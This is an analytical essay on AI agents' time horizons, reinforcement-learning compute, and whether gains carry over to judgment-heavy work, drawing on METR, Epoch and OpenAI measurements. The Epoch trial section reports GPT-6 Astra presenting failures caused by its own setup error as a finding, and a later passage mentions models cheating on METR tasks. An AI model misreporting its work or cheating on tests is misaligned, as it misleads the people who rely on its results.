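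METR expanded its task collection in January 2026. If GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had been relying on memorized solutions to the old tasks, the new tasks should have shortened their horizons, but both horizons rose. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because many of the old tasks remained. It is even weaker evidence on whether practice on similar tasks raised the scores, since the collection still consists largely of software work.

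### Will growth slow as reinforcement learning takes more compute?

The computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow unusually fast while it is only a small share of a developer's total. Suppose the total used for training quadruples each year and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. The developer can multiply the amount used for reinforcement learning by 40 in each of the next two years, raising its share to 10% and then to 100%. After that it can grow no faster than the total, so its growth would fall from 5.3 doublings a year to two. In practice the slowdown would start earlier, because the other stages of training also need computing power.

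A forum post from early 2026 used this reasoning to forecast that time horizons, then doubling about every three and a half months, would grow more slowly during 2026 and return to the older seven-month doubling time in 2027. The author also allowed that AI might instead speed up research enough for growth to accelerate.

METR's trend shows no slowdown so far. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of 110 days (about 3.6 months), almost the same as when the forecast was made. The longest horizons it reported in February and November imply a doubling time of about eight months, but METR measured them on different tasks, so comparing them can neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

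The predicted slowdown in general capability has not happened. The record on Epoch's index rose at an average of about 21 points a year from December 2025 to November 2026, well above the long-run trend, even though no model had beaten the June record by the start of September.

Leading developers do not publish how much of their computing power goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot check the forecast's main premise. Pre-training used most of the computing power for the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which leaves room for reinforcement learning to grow. If frontier developers no longer have that room, gains from agent training should slow, and time horizons may start to lag behind the general index. Horizons may have lagged over the past year, but larger improvements in pre-training could also cause this by raising general capability faster than agent skills.

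## Do the gains carry over to agent work that is new or hard to score?

The gains carry over to some new kinds of agent work, but agents still do much worse on work that needs judgment than on work a computer can check. Agents could be improving just as fast on judgment work from a lower starting point, so the low scores don't show that the gains are narrow. Few tests of judgment compare several generations of models, so there is much less evidence about how fast agents are improving at this work than about how well they do it now.

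### What each explanation predicts

A separate ability to stay on course during long work should help with any long task, including those that no developer trained for or that no program can score. Targeted training should help mainly with tasks that resemble the practice material, most of which have automatic checks. A better scaffold should help wherever an agent lacks tools or memory, regardless of how people score the result. If general capability explains everything, scores on new agent work should rise only as fast as the general index predicts.

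These predictions are about growth, which percentage scores can badly misrepresent. For example, if two agent benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 but have difficulties of 150 and 180, a model whose ability rises from 150 to 160 goes from 50% to 73% on the first and from 5% to 12% on the second. The gain seems not to have carried over to the harder benchmark, even though the same ten-point rise in ability produced both increases.

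### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other fields. Across nine benchmarks, the median doubling time for time horizons was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. METR estimated at the time that software horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In mid-2025, software horizons were therefore growing at about the typical pace or more slowly.

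This is evidence against the existence of an ability that only agents use. The comparison included science questions and mathematics contests, which a model answers without working through a long task. If long-task ability had been improving faster than general ability by 2025, software horizons should have grown faster than exam horizons. However, the comparison predates most of the training aimed at agents, and human working time is a rougher measure of difficulty for an exam question than for a programming project.

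Time horizons differed between fields far more than their growth rates did. In an early version of the comparison, horizons for operating a desktop computer, measured on OSWorld, were about 100 times shorter than in the other fields. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. OSWorld is an agent benchmark with automatic scoring, so horizons can be short even on benchmarks with both features. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

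The strategy game Slay the Spire offers a more recent test of unfamiliar long tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. If "struggling" means winning 10% of runs, this is faster than the general index would suggest. Going from 10% to 90% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI takes a rise of about 21 points in the index, which gains 7 points in six months on its long-run trend and about 10 at its recent pace.

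Compounding errors could explain part of the difference, since one lost fight can end a run. But if each index point removes 16% of errors, as four points per doubling implies, the same improvement would still take about 18 points. The game is therefore some evidence of a surplus on long tasks. However, it is only one game, and people are more likely to report striking progress than ordinary progress. The game also takes little computing power to run, and a computer can record who wins, so developers could easily have trained on it or similar games.

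### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, METR added open-ended tasks from AI research to its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

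On coding and optimization tasks, by contrast, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. This difference would be expected if the gains came from targeted training. As Newsroom America points out, reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

The result for evaluation design provides little evidence about growth. Designs were judged only as useful or not, so they could have improved from hopeless to nearly usable without changing the count. A count of zero is also imprecise when the sample is small. For example, finding no useful designs among 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

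Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. This rules out the extreme view that recent progress is limited to tasks that can be checked automatically. It doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because general capability rose steeply over the same period and should have improved judgment somewhat on its own. There would be a residual only if judgment-heavy agent work had improved more than the general index predicts.

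In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, meaning those with more of the complications of real work. Work can also pass every automated test and still not be good enough for a colleague to accept. In later research, agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure that difference with tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the October round in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded each result against the rubric they would use for an employee, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

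The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a graph too cluttered to read easily.

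In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on the general index.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is exactly the difference between their residuals, because the ECI formula gives two models with equal capability the same predicted score on every benchmark. To calculate each model's residual, we would need a difficulty and a slope for Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.2 could have scored above its prediction, GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored below its own, or both.

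The gap between 65% and 82% equals about 4 index points if scores on Epoch's tasks rise as steeply with the index as ARC-AGI scores do, and 11 if they rise as slowly as WeirdML scores. Either would exceed the gaps of two or three points between closely matched models in 2025. If the two models are not quite tied on the index, that could explain part of the gap, since a lead of two index points would account for 3 to 8 of the 17 percentage points.

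The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation. The October round had only 11, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average difference over 11 tasks is about 17 points, as large as the gap. The tasks also come from a single organization, so some may share a feature that happens to suit Claude.

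The two rounds give a rough idea of change over time. Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, although both companies' newer models scored higher on the general index. If the tasks and grading were the same in both rounds, only Anthropic's models improved on this work. That pattern could come from chance or from differences in what the two companies train for, but not from a long-task ability that grows in all frontier models.

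Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, which makes progress look slower. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Including that task at a score near 100% would have raised an average of 65% over 11 tasks to about 68%. Epoch now partly automates this work, whereas a first attempt by one of its researchers in February failed on every task.

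### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent in early results from the time of GPT-5 completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. More persistence or better tools might fix many of the incomplete projects, but poor quality more often comes from poor judgment.

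Scores this low are almost useless for predicting growth, even if performance depends only on general capability. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 ECI points above GPT-5, which completed 1.7% of the projects. Under the ECI formula, a model with that lead would complete 11% if scores on this benchmark rise with capability as slowly as on WeirdML, and 73% if they rise as steeply as on ARC-AGI.

GDPx is a newer test of professional work that the research firm SemiAnalysis prepared with 14 specialist suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate.

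GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx, ahead of Fable 5.2, but is weak at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2 is ahead. Both tests use realistic professional work, and the two models are nearly equal on the general index, so which one scores higher depends on the work chosen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one model has more of a single agentic ability. The weakness in software is consistent with Lee's figures for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whose software index was two points below its general index.

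### Agents inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they remain unreliable. Udinmwen's summary of the results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

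These results don't divide neatly into code and other work, and practice on programming tasks with automatic checks evidently does not carry over fully to all programming. Developers have targeted programming more than any other field, yet agents do worse on difficult inference code than on monitoring training runs. A company's own software may also be unlike the projects in training data, and a change to it may need to meet requirements that no test covers.

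OpenAI's figures also suggest that working time is a weaker guide to difficulty in real work than in METR's tasks. Naam gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models, extrapolated from the general index, and says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. If that estimate and the 46% describe the same kind of work, a curve through both puts the 50% horizon at about two hours, roughly 11 times the 80% horizon. In METR's original data, the ratio was only four to six. The larger ratio implies that agents at OpenAI fail many short tasks, presumably for reasons unrelated to length.

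A two-hour horizon is much shorter than the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. Differences in the human times could explain part of the gap. METR says its times are for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. If an employee needs 30 minutes for work that takes a newcomer two hours, the same agent's horizon will be two doublings shorter when measured in employees' time.

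Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If this is right, the rapid growth on checkable tasks has not fully carried over to daily research.

One objection Naam answers is that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of tasks are impossible regardless of length, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If agents fail at a constant rate as they work, this roughly halves the measured horizon. But a steady share of impossible tasks shortens earlier and later horizons by the same factor, so it explains why horizons are short but not why they grow slowly.

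A change in the tasks better explains the slow measured growth. If staff hand over harder work as agents improve, success rates on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this by giving successive models largely the same tasks. Four months of data from inside one company can't show how much of the slowdown is real.

### Which tasks beat their time-horizon curve?

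A 2026 forum post looked for differences of this kind within METR's own tasks. It started from the common view that agents are unusually strong on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If that view is right, a task's features should predict whether agents do better or worse on it than its length suggests.

For each task, the author subtracted the success rate predicted by a model's time-horizon curve from the model's actual success rate, then averaged these residuals over two models from Anthropic (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex). The residuals measure success relative to what task length predicts, rather than what general capability predicts.

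GPT-5.4 then rated the tasks on about 25 features while working inside each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have. The features included whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether the task resembled likely training material, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it. Others were more directly about length, such as whether the task split into many short pieces or required one person to keep track of everything throughout.

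The results were mostly negative. The three features preregistered as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Among a wider set of features, only whether known approaches were sufficient had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. With so many features and measures tested, one marginal result is weak evidence.

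This finding is weaker evidence against the targeted-training explanation than it may seem. METR's tasks are automatically scored and mostly technical. If nearly all of them resemble what developers train on, the collection has few other tasks to compare them with.

Errors in the data would also make any real effect look weaker. Some human times are wrong, and a task whose recorded time is too long will look unusually easy for agents. Models that cheat score zero, even on tasks they could have completed honestly. The author spot-checked GPT-5.4's ratings and found them reasonable, but several features were vague, and yes-or-no ratings can't show degree.

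The author still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. The author suspects that the difference depends mostly on how closely a task resembles training material and on whether an agent can improve its work in small steps and see the score rise, as when it makes a program run faster. These two features are hard to separate because developers prefer to train on tasks that allow such steps.

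METR ran into the same difficulty with MirrorCode, a programming benchmark where agents do better than on METR's main task collection. METR suggested that the precise specifications might make the work easier, or that companies might already train on similar tasks. A test of transfer would need tasks that are easy to check but unlike anything in training, and such tasks don't stay unfamiliar for long once published.

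### Low scores or slow growth?

Most of the evidence on judgment shows how good agents are at it, rather than how fast they are improving. Agents do best on coding with clear goals and worst on designing studies or deciding what matters in the results. This pattern fits well with targeted training, but it could have existed before anyone trained models on agent tasks. Judgment may be hard to learn from text, in which case it would lag even if models improved broadly.

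The evidence on growth is mixed. Scores on judgment-heavy tasks are improving in METR's tests, and Anthropic's score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points between rounds. OpenAI's score did not rise, and its internal horizon grew slowly. None of these comparisons covers enough tasks or time to show whether performance on hard-to-score work is improving as fast as the general index.

Poor judgment is also weak evidence against a separate long-task ability. In Epoch's November tests, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent could make all of these mistakes on a short task, and an agent that chose a bad plan could still follow it faithfully for days. Long tasks that are unfamiliar but need little judgment would be a fairer test, and Slay the Spire comes closest.

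Poor scaffolding is the least likely explanation for the weak results on judgment. More memory or better tools might help models finish freelance projects they now leave incomplete, but a model that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery already has the information it needs to recognize the error.

Growth in judgment would be easier to measure if the same people compared anonymous work from several generations of models. Suppose judges prefer a 2025 model's study design to a 2024 model's in 65% of pairs, and a 2026 model's to the 2025 model's in 80%. On a logistic scale, the gains are 0.6 and 1.4 units, so improvement has sped up, even if none of the designs is good enough to use. Dividing those gains by the gains in general capability over the same periods would show whether judgment is falling behind.
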